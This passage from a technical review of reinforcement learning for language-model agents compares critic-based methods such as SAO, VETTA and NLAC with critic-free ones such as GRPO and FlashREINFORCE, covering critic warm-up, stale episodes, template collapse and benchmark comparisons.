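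NLAC's advantage probably comes from critiques that can point to a better action, rather than from more accurate predictions. The researchers had another model convert each critique into a probability of success, then compared these probabilities with the outcomes of 100 episodes. On retail tasks, explained variance was 0.33 for the written critiques, 0.41 for an ordinary number-valued critic trained on the same episodes, and 0.18 for an untrained critic. The conversion may have lost some information from the critiques.

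The paper also proves that NLAC's critiques rank actions in the same order as true action values. But the proof assumes most of what one would want it to show, because it takes for granted that combining two descriptions in words has the same effect as adding discounted numbers inside the model.

For each transition, NLAC has the model write at least four texts: the predicted future, the target evaluation, the critique and the rewritten action. Reasoning models must write two more to remove references to information the critic or actor shouldn't have. The paper doesn't compare the compute this takes with PPO's. A version that mixed new and stored episodes did about as well with half as many new ones, which could make up for the extra writing where interaction is slow.

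Training was also unstable. As training changed the model, it got worse at following the prompts for the other roles, and every run eventually collapsed to a score of zero. The researchers stopped training before that point. A penalty for drifting from the initial model prevented the collapse, but training for longer then brought little improvement.

### Less computation or more

These results seem to point in opposite directions. VETTA's critic works with 2 of 28 blocks and *Odysseus* uses a small image network, while GenAC and NLAC have the critic write hundreds of tokens. The tasks differ in several ways:

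| Critic | Task | Reward | What the critic must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VETTA: two blocks | Household tasks, shopping | At the end, plus small penalties for invalid actions | Whether the steps so far match the goal |
| *Odysseus*: image network | Platform game | Every turn | How far Mario will get soon |
| SWEET-RL: language model with the reference | Programming with a person | At the end | Whether a response serves a known solution |
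| GenAC: written reasoning, then a number | Mathematics | At the end | Whether the reasoning so far is sound, and whether the actor can finish it |
| NLAC: written critique | Customer service, 20 Questions | At the end | What the other party will do, and which action would be better |

How much of the agent's progress appears in the text or image explains the success of small critics better than reward density does. Reward density can explain the small critic's success in *Odysseus*, but not in VETTA, whose tasks give a reward only for complete success. In ALFWorld, the text states that the agent has picked up the book, and WebShop displays the chosen colour. A partial proof doesn't show which steps are wrong, so the critic has to check them.

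Shan and colleagues found that one-pass critics didn't improve with size, and Chen and colleagues found that a one-pass critic could lose most of its layers without harming the actor. Both results suggest that a large one-pass critic wastes computation. They conflict less with GenAC's results than they seem to, because GenAC uses its extra computation to write out steps, each of which can use the results of earlier ones.

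This explanation has not been tested directly. None of these studies tried a two-block critic on mathematics or a generative critic on ALFWorld, and Chen and colleagues measured the actor's success, not the accuracy of the critic's values. A small critic is the sensible first choice for an agent whose observations show its progress. A reasoning critic is easier to justify when errors stay hidden for many turns, as they can in software repair, but the evidence for it so far is mostly better value predictions in mathematics and a gain of about one point for the actor.

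### Judging an agent while it runs

A critic can also help an agent without training it. The agent proposes several responses at each turn, the critic scores them, and only the best one goes to the environment. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues compared critics this way on ColBench, with a fixed Llama-3.1-8B actor. Their SWEET-RL critic gave the largest gains as the number of candidates grew. An untrained Llama model that was also given the reference solution, which is hidden from the actor, helped only a little because the length and format of a response easily influenced its scores. A critic trained to predict the chance of success, with the same hidden solution, also did worse than the SWEET-RL critic.

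This was only a test of the critics, since a user who had the reference solution wouldn't need the agent. In real use, a critic has to work with what the agent can see, and removing the reference greatly reduced the benefit.

A critic could instead watch for episodes that are likely to fail and interrupt them. Predicting failures accurately is not enough to prevent them, because an interruption can also derail an agent that was doing well. Let $f$ be the share of episodes that would fail, and let the critic flag a share $d$ of these and a share $q$ of the others. If an interruption rescues a share $h$ of the failing episodes it reaches and ruins a share $b$ of the good ones, the success rate changes by

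$$f\,d\,h-(1-f)\,q\,b$$

Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 100 episodes, and the critic flags 18 of those and 8 of the 80 good ones, so it is right 90% of the time. If interrupting the flagged episodes rescues a fifth of the failing ones and ruins half of the good ones, the agent gains 3.6 successes and loses 4. With an agent that fails in 60 of 100 episodes, the same critic would add about 9 successes on balance. Because the critic is equally accurate in both cases, accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps. Testing that requires interrupting real episodes and comparing the results with those of the agent left alone.

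A state-value critic's prediction often drops only after the environment has responded, when the customer's order has already changed. To prevent such a mistake, the critic must judge the action before the agent carries it out, as action-value critics and NLAC's written critiques do. The agent must also have a better action available.

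## How actor and critic destabilise each other

The critic learns from episodes that the actor generates, and the actor learns from advantages that depend on the critic, so an error in either model can affect both. If the critic overvalues a state, the advantages favour actions that lead there. The actor then takes those actions more often, which changes its episodes. Because the critic learned from the old episodes, its predictions are now wrong about other states too. Hou and colleagues consider this mutual dependence the main source of instability when training uses one episode per task.

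In the bed example, a critic that predicted 0.4 for the right product page and 0.6 for the wrong one made the wrong click more likely, although the right page leads to success four times as often. If the share of right clicks then falls from 50% to 20%, the true value of the results page drops from 0.5 to 0.32. The critic's prediction of 0.5 for that page, which was correct, is now 0.18 too high. The right product page also appears in only about 26 of 128 episodes instead of 64, so the critic has less data to correct its original error.

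The loop can also repair the damage. The wrong page now appears in about 102 episodes, most of which fail, so the critic lowers the page's predicted value. The run recovers if this happens before the actor has almost stopped clicking on the correct bed. Most remedies either make the critic accurate sooner or limit how much the actor changes in the meantime.

### An untrained critic

A critic usually starts as a copy of a language model with a newly initialised output layer, so its first predictions are unrelated to the reward. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight tasks on cloud-hosted Android phones. Another language model judged success, so every return lay between 0 and 1. With a randomly initialised critic, the actor collapsed immediately. The critic's predictions could fall far outside this range, which produced large,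 meaningless advantages.

Either of two changes prevented the collapse. The first was a 30-step warm-up in which only the critic trained. The second was initialising the output layer so that the critic first predicted about 0.1 for every state. A constant prediction doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, but it does little harm, because a success makes all the actions the agent took more likely and a failure makes them slightly less likely. The second change also led to faster learning, because the actor could start training at once. Beechey and colleagues still recommend a warm-up in case the chosen constant is far from the real success rate.

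In *T1*, the explained variance of a critic without warm-up started at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. At −33.6, the variance of the advantages was about 35 times that of the returns. With a warm-up, explained variance never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The warm-up consisted of training the actor and critic for one pass over a set of tasks, then keeping the critic and discarding the trained actor.

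*EVPO* (2026) tests whether the critic's early predictions cause the harm. In two small games, the algorithm replaced those predictions with the batch's average return for the first 50 training steps (Sokoban) or 25 (FrozenLake), roughly the period when explained variance was negative. The critic kept training in the background. Replacing the predictions improved on ordinary PPO in both games, and so did training the critic alone for 200 steps, but using the average lets the actor learn from the start.

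Yuan and colleagues found that starting the critic from a reward model pushes the actor towards short answers. A reward model learns to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's predictions rise as a response nears completion, and early tokens get credit for the rise. In their experiments, response length and test accuracy fell together from the beginning of training. Length did not affect the answer checker's scores, so the shortening had to come from the advantages.

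Their remedy is value pretraining, a longer form of warm-up:

1. Freeze the actor and let it generate responses.
2. Train the critic on the observed returns until its loss and explained variance level off.
3. Save the critic and start every later experiment from it.

The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic learns the range of the rewards in the fast phase and then, in the slow phase, which tokens help. If so, a constant starting prediction replaces only the fast phase. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They attribute the decline at 150 to overfitting, but each setting has only one result, so it could also be chance.

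In that study, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and PPO with a pretrained critic scored 29.4%. The second run also seems to have used a different $\lambda$, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pretraining alone. The collapse in length did disappear after pretraining.

Hou and colleagues describe the cold start as a major bottleneck for agents too. Their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), pretrains the critic on much more data and adds a 10-step warm-up. They have not released the pretrained critic or the data.

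### Comparing episodes until the critic is ready

In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced SAO without the pretrained critic to see how much worse it would perform. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with text alone and once with a Python tool it could use over up to 16 turns. When the actor started training at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 for text and −5 for tool use. It reached zero around step 30 for text and step 36 for tool use.

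With the tool, the agent was already behind at step 25, solving about 44% of its training problems while agents that learned from group comparisons solved about 55%. With text alone, the agent fell behind only after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive. A cold critic is therefore a good explanation for the early deficit with the tool, but a weaker one for the later deficit with text.

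Li²SAO avoids the cold start by training the actor on group comparisons at first, as GRPO does, with eight responses per problem. The critic learns from the same responses but doesn't yet affect the actor. Its target is the response's reward minus the group's average:

$$\tilde G_i=R_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j$$

With ordinary returns, the critic could greatly reduce its loss just by recognising easy problems. Subtracting each problem's average return removes that shortcut, so the critic has to learn which responses to the same problem succeed. A second loss penalises the critic unless it values the end of a successful response at least 0.1 higher than the end of a failed one.

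The algorithm switches to one response per problem and GAE once the critic passes a test. For ten steps in a row, the critic's explained variance must exceed 0.2 and it must rank successes above failures in more than 65% of pairs. In the two experiments, the switch happened at steps 142 and 137. The test uses only the last token of each response, when the answer is complete, so a critic can pass it and still misjudge the early turns, where an agent most needs credit assignment.

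At the switch, the critic's target changes back to the ordinary return, so its predictions are too low by roughly the problem's success rate. An equal offset at every token acts almost like a different baseline, so it should mainly add noise until the critic adjusts.

| Accuracy on AIME problems (%) | Text, step 100 | Text, step 500 | Tool, step 100 | Tool, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAO without pretraining | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
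| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Avoiding a poor critic can't explain all of the large early gains. At step 100, Li²SAO was still training its actor on group comparisons alone, yet it already led GRPO by 7.4 points on text problems. That lead must come from the two methods' different treatment of outdated tokens or from chance. Because this lead is larger than any of the gains at step 500, those later gains are hard to attribute to the critic.

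On software repair, SAO without pretraining solved 25.4% of tasks with one 30-billion-parameter model and 53.2% with another, while Li²SAO solved 27.2% and 54.2%. With 500 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences are too small to show which method is better.

### Episodes that end too soon

Some episodes stop before the agent has finished, because a phone crashes or a response reaches the length limit. In theory, GAE should bootstrap after a crash, using the critic's last prediction as the best guess of the missing return. If the critic predicted 0.6 just before the phone disconnected, the future value would be 0.6. But Beechey and colleagues found that using zero instead led to faster learning and a higher final success rate. Zero is too pessimistic when the agent was doing well, but it is always wrong in the same direction, while an inaccurate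 critic can be too high or too low. If crashes are random, the pessimism also affects good and bad actions alike, except that it penalises slow routes more because they leave more time for a crash.

Length limits need different treatment, because the actor can influence how often it reaches them. Many developers exclude cut-off responses from training because the rewards for those responses are noisy. *EasyPPO* shows that excluding them from the critic's training as well can have the opposite of the intended effect.

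Suppose an agent finishes half of its episodes and succeeds in 80% of those, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for a failed or cut-off episode. The true value at the start is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished episodes predicts 0.8. Successes get an advantage of +0.2 and failures −0.8, which average to zero over the finished episodes. Training therefore favours success over failure but doesn't make finishing more likely. A critic trained on all episodes predicts 0.4, so successes get +0.6 and finished failures −0.4, with an average of +0.4. This makes finishing more likely, even if the actor never trains on the cut-off episodes.

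The researchers compared these options by training a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

- When they excluded cut-off responses from both models' training, nearly every response eventually hit the limit, while the average reward of the finished ones kept rising.
- When they excluded nothing, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
- When they excluded cut-off responses only from the actor's training, the run was the most stable, although the reward still dropped sharply once, near step 160.

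If developers logged only the reward of finished episodes, the first option would look successful, so they should also track the share of episodes that are cut off.

### A critic that falls behind or jumps around

Even a critic that starts well has to keep up with a changing actor. SAO updates the critic twice for every actor update and trains it at five times the actor's learning rate. With only one critic update per actor update, the critic's explained variance was clearly lower after about 400 steps, so the second update helps mainly late in training.

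Another warning sign in Hou and colleagues' early experiments was that the critic's gradients were much larger than the actor's. They traced the large gradients to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The expert layers, which process each position separately, were fairly stable. SAO therefore freezes the critic's attention layers during reinforcement learning and trains the expert layers. Hou and colleagues suggest that the original model's attention already finds the relevant parts of an episode.

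They removed each choice in turn while training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool:

| Version | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per actor update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All of the critic's parameters trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |

Both changes lowered the scores on both benchmarks. The second update made the larger difference on BeyondAIME, and freezing made the larger difference on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 2.3 points is less than one problem on average. The graphs of explained variance and gradient size are better evidence than these scores that the choices stabilise the critic.

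Uneven noise between tasks can also produce large critic gradients. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one task and 0.1 on another, even an accurate critic gets gradients about five times as large from the first task, and those gradients are only noise. *EasyPPO* divides each task's critic loss by the standard deviation of that task's returns. This doesn't change the best prediction, because every response to a task gets the same weight. The method also splits each batch into four smaller critic updates and limits the size of each, so one extreme response affects only a quarter of the batch.

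Together with the treatment of cut-off responses, these changes kept training stable in programming, mathematics and multi-turn search. In search, the best validation score was 9.5% higher than PPO's in relative terms, though each method had only one run per task. The weighting needs several episodes of the same task (16 or 32 in these experiments) to estimate the standard deviation, so it doesn't suit SAO, which collects one per task.

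### Episodes from several versions of the actor

Asynchronous systems generate and train at the same time, so that hardware doesn't sit idle while the longest episodes finish. Some pause generation in the middle of an episode, load the actor's new parameters and continue from the text written so far. An episode may therefore start with version 40 of the actor and end with version 45.

PPO's probability ratio compares the current actor with the one that generated the batch, but here several versions of the actor generated it. Storing every version to recompute the old probabilities would be impractical, so SAO records each token's probability when it is generated and divides the current probability by that value. A token's ratio can therefore be far from 1 before the first update on it, whereas in ordinary PPO every ratio starts at 1.

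This makes a gap in PPO's clipping more important. PPO limits a ratio only on the side where the update has already gone far in the direction that the advantage favours. SAO drops a token whenever its ratio $\rho$ leaves a fixed interval, whatever the sign of the advantage. It multiplies the token's advantage by

$$f(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}<\rho<1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

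For mathematics with Python, the interval runs from 0.7 to 6. The table compares this with PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Positive | Raises the probability, weight 0.1 | Drops the token |
| 0.1 | Negative | No effect | Drops the token |
| 2 | Positive | No effect | Raises the probability, weight 2 |
| 2 | Negative | Lowers the probability, weight 2 | Lowers the probability, weight 2 |
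| 8 | Positive | No effect | Drops the token |
| 8 | Negative | Lowers the probability, weight 8 | Drops the token |

The last row shows the dangerous case. The current actor is eight times as likely to write the token as the old one was, so PPO multiplies the penalty by eight. SAO ignores such a token and therefore never learns from it. SAO's interval has a much higher upper limit than PPO's, so SAO also keeps some updates that PPO would block.

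In tests by Hou and colleagues, the critic-based method VAPO collapsed near step 90. Its clipping let outdated tokens through, so the log showed almost no clipped tokens, which could be mistaken for a sign of healthy training. GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed near step 160 but trained stably with SAO's ratio rule. Stale episodes can therefore make training collapse even without a critic.

Hou and colleagues score collapsed runs at their last valid point. VAPO's 91.3% on AIME 2025 therefore comes from a run of about 90 steps, while SAO could train for around 1,000. The gap between the two scores partly reflects training length, although SAO's benefit is that it can keep training.

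Stale episodes don't always cause trouble. When Beechey and colleagues went from 8 phones to 32, more old experience accumulated between updates, but the agent reached about the same success rate. They used only eight tasks, and the result may not hold for much longer episodes.

The ratio rule corrects only the actor's update. The critic still learns from returns that older actors produced, so stale episodes also make it lag further behind the current actor. Collecting one episode per task helps, because no finished episode has to wait for the rest of a group. When Bai, Wang and colleagues switched from groups to single responses, the average age of their training data fell sharply.

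SAO also worked at a much larger scale, in the agent training of GLM-5.2. Hou and colleagues don't report ablations at that size, so it's unclear which parts of SAO the larger model needed.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the task

An actor can also deteriorate in ways that have little to do with the critic. Developers often watch its entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. Falling entropy may mean only that the actor has become more confident, but if it falls too far, the actor repeats the same behaviour and stops finding better alternatives.

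Entropy can also stay high while the reasoning becomes useless. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. A shopping agent might begin every turn with some version of "I should compare the options and choose the best match", whether it is looking for a bed or a lamp. The wording varies, so entropy looks healthy, but the reasoning no longer depends on the task. The total variety of the reasoning $Z$ has two parts:

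$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is everything the agent has read before it starts to reason, and $Z$ is its reasoning. $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input, which entropy logs usually track. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. In template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ falls while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information with a matching test. The actor calculates the probability of each piece of reasoning given every prompt in the batch, and the matching score is how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With eight prompts, pure templates would score 12.5%, the same as guessing. In their experiments, the matching score fell well before the success rate did. Across runs with different settings, one version of the measure had only a moderate correlation with success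 (+0.39), but the correlation for entropy had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.14).

They trace the collapse to tasks on which all episodes get similar rewards. A task's rewards contribute to the gradient at most in proportion to their standard deviation. Two terms often added to the objective, a penalty for drifting from the initial model and a bonus for entropy, don't shrink with that standard deviation. When the rewards hardly differ, these terms dominate and push the actor's reasoning in the same way whatever the task. The entropy bonus can also hide the problem by keeping the wording varied.

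Their remedy is to rank the tasks in each batch by the variance of their rewards and train only on those at the top, which together account for about 90% of the total variance. On Sokoban, this raised the peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO and from 12.1% to 21.1% with GRPO. On FrozenLake, the peak rose by 10.9 points with PPO but fell by 3 with GRPO. The benefit on FrozenLake disappeared when they made the game very random, because much of the variance then came from luck. Like the weighting in *EasyPPO*, the filter needs several episodes per task.

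Template collapse occurred with PPO and with methods that have no critic, so the critic isn't its root cause, but a poor critic could make it worse. When every episode of a task earns the same reward, an inaccurate critic still produces advantages that are pure noise, whereas GRPO's advantages are all zero.

Uniform rewards can also stop learning altogether. *CIGPO* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter search agent trained with GRPO improved at first but eventually broke the required format in every episode. Every attempt received the same penalty, so every advantage was zero and the actor could not recover. The logged "critic score" was exactly −2.000, but GRPO has no critic, so this was presumably the average reward. An accurate critic would not have helped at that point, because it would have predicted −2 and the advantage would still have been zero. Rewarding individual turns for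 useful information prevented the collapse and raised the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0.252 to 0.518.

Some of these failures look alike in the logs. For example, responses can get shorter because the critic undervalues early tokens, but Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning shrank as the model relied more on templates. Negative explained variance early in training would point to the critic as the cause, while a falling matching score would point to templates.

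| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Possible without a critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success drops at once; explained variance is far below 0 | Untrained critic | Pretraining or warm-up; group comparisons at first | No |
| Responses shorten from the first steps | Critic started from a reward model | Value pretraining | No |
| Finished episodes improve, but more are cut off | Critic trained only on finished episodes | Train the critic on all episodes | No |
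| Explained variance stays low late in training, or critic gradients are large | Critic lags or is unstable | More critic updates; frozen attention layers | No |
| Sudden collapse in asynchronous training, with few clipped tokens | Stale episodes | Drop tokens whose ratio leaves a fixed interval | Yes |
| Entropy is high, but the reasoning would fit any task | Rewards differ too little within tasks | Train on tasks with more varied rewards | Yes |
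| All rewards are equal and the actor's loss is zero | Every episode fails in the same way | Return to an earlier checkpoint; reward useful turns | Yes |

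## Whether a critic does better than comparing episodes

A critic is a second model to train, its early predictions can ruin the actor, and even a trained critic can be far from the true values. Comparing several episodes of the same task avoids these problems, because their average reward estimates the actor's success rate from the first update, with no warm-up.

Comparing episodes in groups has drawbacks too. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time and each group has eight episodes. All eight fail in 43% of groups ($0.9^8$), and the actor learns nothing from those groups. If one episode in ten takes much longer than the rest, 57% of groups ($1 - 0.9^8$) contain at least one slow episode, and the finished episodes go out of date while they wait for it. Plain group comparison also gives every turn in an episode the same credit.

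A critic can avoid all of these costs, but researchers have also found ways to reduce them without one.

### Comparing actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* introduces GiGPO, which makes two comparisons. According to Zhang, the outer one compares whole episodes, as GRPO does, and the inner one compares turns that began in the same environment state. The inner advantage is the return from a turn minus its group's average return, and GiGPO adds it to the episode's advantage.

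Suppose an agent tries four times to buy a black queen-sized bed, and every search leads to the same results page:

- In episode A, it clicks on the right bed, chooses black and buys it.
- In episode B, it clicks on the right bed but buys it without choosing black, and fails.
- In episode C, it clicks on the wrong bed and buys it, and fails.
- In episode D, it clicks on the wrong bed, goes back, clicks on the right one, chooses black and buys it.

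With a discount of 0.9 per turn, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the inner comparison gives these advantages:

| State | Episode | Action | Return | Inner advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results page | A | Right bed | 0.81 | +0.35 |
| Results page | B | Right bed | 0 | −0.46 |
| Results page | C | Wrong bed | 0 | −0.46 |
| Results page | D, first visit | Wrong bed | 0.66 | +0.20 |
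| Results page | D, second visit | Right bed | 0.81 | +0.35 |
| Right bed's page | A | Choose black | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Right bed's page | B | Buy | 0 | −0.60 |
| Right bed's page | D | Choose black | 0.90 | +0.30 |

On the page for the correct bed, the comparison identifies B's mistake. It works less well on the results page, where B's correct click is blamed for the later mistake. D's wrong click gets credit because the agent recovered. It gets less credit than a correct click would, because the detour delayed the reward. More episodes would average out such errors.

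If a state occurs only once, there is no other turn to compare with, so the inner advantage is zero. All episodes of a task share the first state, but later states may never repeat. A search agent's results depend on the exact words of its query, and a coding agent's files differ after almost every edit. In such tasks, GiGPO gives little more information than GRPO. Looser matching would create larger groups, but it could also combine states with different chances of success. Even exact matching ignores the agent's memory. On the agent's second visit to the results page in episode D, its memory already includes which bed is wrong.

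### Values from graphs and trees of episodes

Some methods go further and estimate values from the connections between states. Chen and colleagues describe Gated-BEPO, which links episodes into a graph and calculates each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. This is bootstrapping without a critic network. In its simplest form, with no discount, the calculation for the four attempts is:

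$$V(\text{right})=\tfrac23,\qquad V(\text{wrong})=\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12V(\text{results}),\qquad V(\text{results})=\tfrac35V(\text{right})+\tfrac25V(\text{wrong})$$

Two of the three visits to the right bed's page led to success. From the wrong bed's page, the agent bought that bed once and went back once. Solving the equations gives a value of 0.5 for the results page and 0.25 for the wrong bed's page. Every click on the right bed now has an advantage of about +0.17, even in the failed episode B, and every click on the wrong bed has an advantage of −0.25, even in the successful episode D.

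An accurate critic would make the same correction, but here the estimate of 2/3 comes from only three visits and has a standard error of about 0.27. A critic can combine evidence from similar pages across thousands of tasks, whereas the graph can use only states that match.

An algorithm can also create repeated states by returning to a chosen turn and letting the actor continue from it several times. The episodes then form a tree, and the average result of each branch estimates its value. AT²PO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, derives turn advantages from tree search. The environment must be restored for each continuation, and resetting a software container or a browser can take seconds or minutes. AgentPRM trains a critic with TD learning to avoid these resets, and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling turns by repeated continuations.

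### Credit from a known answer

When a task has a known answer, a method can check how much each turn helps the model predict it. *TRACE* (July 2026) scores a turn by how much more predictable it makes that answer. Zhang gives a closely related formula for IGPO, an earlier method based on information gain:

$$c_t=\log P(\text{success}\mid h_{1:t})-\log P(\text{success}\mid h_{1:t-1})$$

Here $h_{1:t}$ is the history through turn $t$, and $c_t$ is the turn's credit. The probability can come from a separate verifier or from the language model itself. Suppose a search agent's probability of giving the right answer is 0.05 at the start, 0.4 after one search, 0.2 after a misleading page and 0.8 after a third search. The three turns get credits of 2.08, −0.69 and 1.39. The useful searches get positive credit even if the agent then answers incorrectly. The method also doesn't require any state to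 repeat.

These credits resemble TD residuals, with the probability in place of the critic's value. But because the credits use a logarithm, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns as much credit as raising it from 0.1 to 1, although the second change adds far more to the expected reward.

The approach doesn't suit tasks without a reference answer. A coding agent can repair a program in many acceptable ways, so the probability of one particular repair is a poor measure of progress. Some necessary turns, such as logging in to a database, provide no information about the answer. A page that lists the right answer among several wrong ones may make the right answer more predictable without helping the agent choose it.

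### One episode per task without a critic

None of these methods is needed just to train on one episode per task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline, even though every episode comes from a different task. The actor's objective is

$$L(\theta)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{m_i\,(R_i-\bar R)}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}(\theta)$$

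where $B$ is the number of episodes, $R_i$ is an episode's reward, $\bar R$ is the batch average, $T_i$ is the number of generated tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability ratio. The factor $m_i$ is 1 if the actor's token probabilities have changed little, on average, since it generated the episode. Otherwise it is 0, and the algorithm drops the whole episode.

A batch average is a cruder baseline than a task's own average. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, rewards have a variance of 0.25 around the batch average but only 0.09 around each task's true average. A critic that predicted the right success rate for each type of task could also reduce the variance to 0.09, with just one episode per task. The batch average leaves more noise, but it lets each update cover more tasks and needs no critic.

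Dividing by $T_i$ prevents long episodes from dominating the update. Suppose half of the episodes succeed in 1,000 tokens and half fail in 3,000. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out if every episode has the same weight. If every token has the same weight, the failures count three times as much, and the average advantage per token is −0.25. When Hu and colleagues switched to weighting every token equally, responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit.

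*FlashREINFORCE* was compared with GRPO on mathematics problems with a Python tool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO stopped using the tool within about 200 steps, and its average accuracy at step 600 was 30.3%. With *FlashREINFORCE*, the model kept using the tool and reached 37.0%. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% with *FlashREINFORCE* and 60.3% with GRPO, although the training data were about eight updates old for *FlashREINFORCE* and only about one update old for GRPO.

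Most of that lead may come from the objective rather than from using single episodes. In a more controlled test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both versions used the same objective, data and delay. One trained on 128 tasks once each and the other on 32 tasks four times each, with the group average as its baseline. Their accuracies were within 0.5 points of each other.

A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with *FlashREINFORCE* completed 98.3% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 96.5% in unfamiliar ones. The method gave every token in an episode the same advantage, so ALFWorld evidently doesn't require separate credit for each turn when the rest of the training works well.

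Hou and colleagues replaced SAO's critic with a running average of the last eight rewards for each problem, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. They take this as evidence that a well-trained critic is necessary. But the model had scored 80.4% before reinforcement learning, so training with the running average did not improve its score. A likely reason is that older versions of the actor had earned most of the eight rewards. The *FlashREINFORCE* results show that other critic-free baselines can work with single episodes.

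Hou and colleagues found a similar delay in a simulation of online learning. A model wrote answers in a style it chose from a list, and the researchers changed the rewarded style twice during training. The critic-based agent recovered quickly after each change. An agent whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards recovered more slowly and reached lower rewards, because old rewards stayed in the average. Averaging only the newest batch would reduce this delay, but the researchers didn't test that.

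### The direct comparisons

The table gathers the main comparisons. Scores are percentages unless the task column states otherwise.

| Source | Model | Task | With a critic | Without a critic | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 30B | SWE-bench Verified | SAO 29.8 | GRPO 27.0 | Same ratio rule; 1 episode per task for SAO, 8 for GRPO |
| Hou and colleagues | 30B | AIME 2025 with Python | SAO 97.3 | GRPO 93.5; running average 79.8 | As above, but 1 episode per task for the running average |
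| Ren and colleagues | 4B | BrowseComp-Plus | PPO 40.9 | GRPO 39.3 | 8 episodes per task; one run, best checkpoint |
| Ren and colleagues | 4B | GAIA | PPO 31.7 | GRPO 33.9 | As above |
| Ren and colleagues | 4B | HLE | PPO 7.2 | GRPO 8.5 | As above |
| Ren and colleagues | 4B | Automation Bench | PPO 11.7 | GRPO 4.3 | As above; private training data |
| Ren and colleagues | 30B | Automation Bench | PPO 14.2 | GRPO 5.0 | As above |
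| Li and colleagues | 3B | WebShop (reward) | Turn-PPO 0.75 | GRPO 0.72 | 1 episode per task for PPO, 16 for GRPO |
| Li and colleagues | 3B | Sokoban (reward) | Turn-PPO 2.29 | GRPO crashed | 16 episodes per task for both |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | ALFWorld | Turn-PPO 94.3; VETTA 95.5 | GRPO 77.6; GiGPO 90.2 | Critic-free scores copied from the GiGPO paper |
| Chen and colleagues | 3B | Sokoban, sparse rewards | Turn-PPO 78.1; VETTA 84.9 | GRPO 28.7; GiGPO 63.8 | 1 episode per task with a critic, 8 without; one training run |
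| Chen and colleagues | 3B | Sokoban, dense rewards | Turn-PPO 78.7; VETTA 80.7 | GRPO 60.9; GiGPO 47.7 | As above |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | ScienceWorld | Turn-PPO 50.7; VETTA 52.2 | GRPO 38.1; GiGPO 40.2 | As above |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3B | Average of ten visual tests | Token-level PPO 81; HyGAE 91 | GRPO 38 | GRPO scored 0 on three robot-arm tasks |

The best critic-based method leads in most comparisons, but ordinary PPO does not reliably beat GRPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led on five of the nine measures that Ren and colleagues report, and GRPO led on the other four. With the 30-billion-parameter model, PPO led on eight of the nine. On Sokoban with dense rewards, Chen and colleagues got 29.2% with token-level PPO across turns and 60.9% with GRPO.

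Other studies also found no consistent advantage for a critic. In the customer-service and 20 Questions tests of *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, PPO and GRPO each led in three of six comparisons. In the SP3O study of single-answer reasoning, GRPO beat ordinary PPO in three of four. Both methods were baselines in these studies, so the researchers had little reason to favour either. A critic's advantage therefore seems to depend on how researchers train it and use its predictions.

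The software and mathematics results fit this explanation. Hou and colleagues report that a version of SAO with "DIS only", their name for the stricter ratio rule, scored 94.2% on AIME 2025, 0.7 points above GRPO with the same rule. They don't explain what this version leaves out, but if it has an ordinary critic, most of SAO's lead comes from their changes to critic training. SAO and GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps, so a shorter experiment could have missed the difference.

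### How fair the comparisons are

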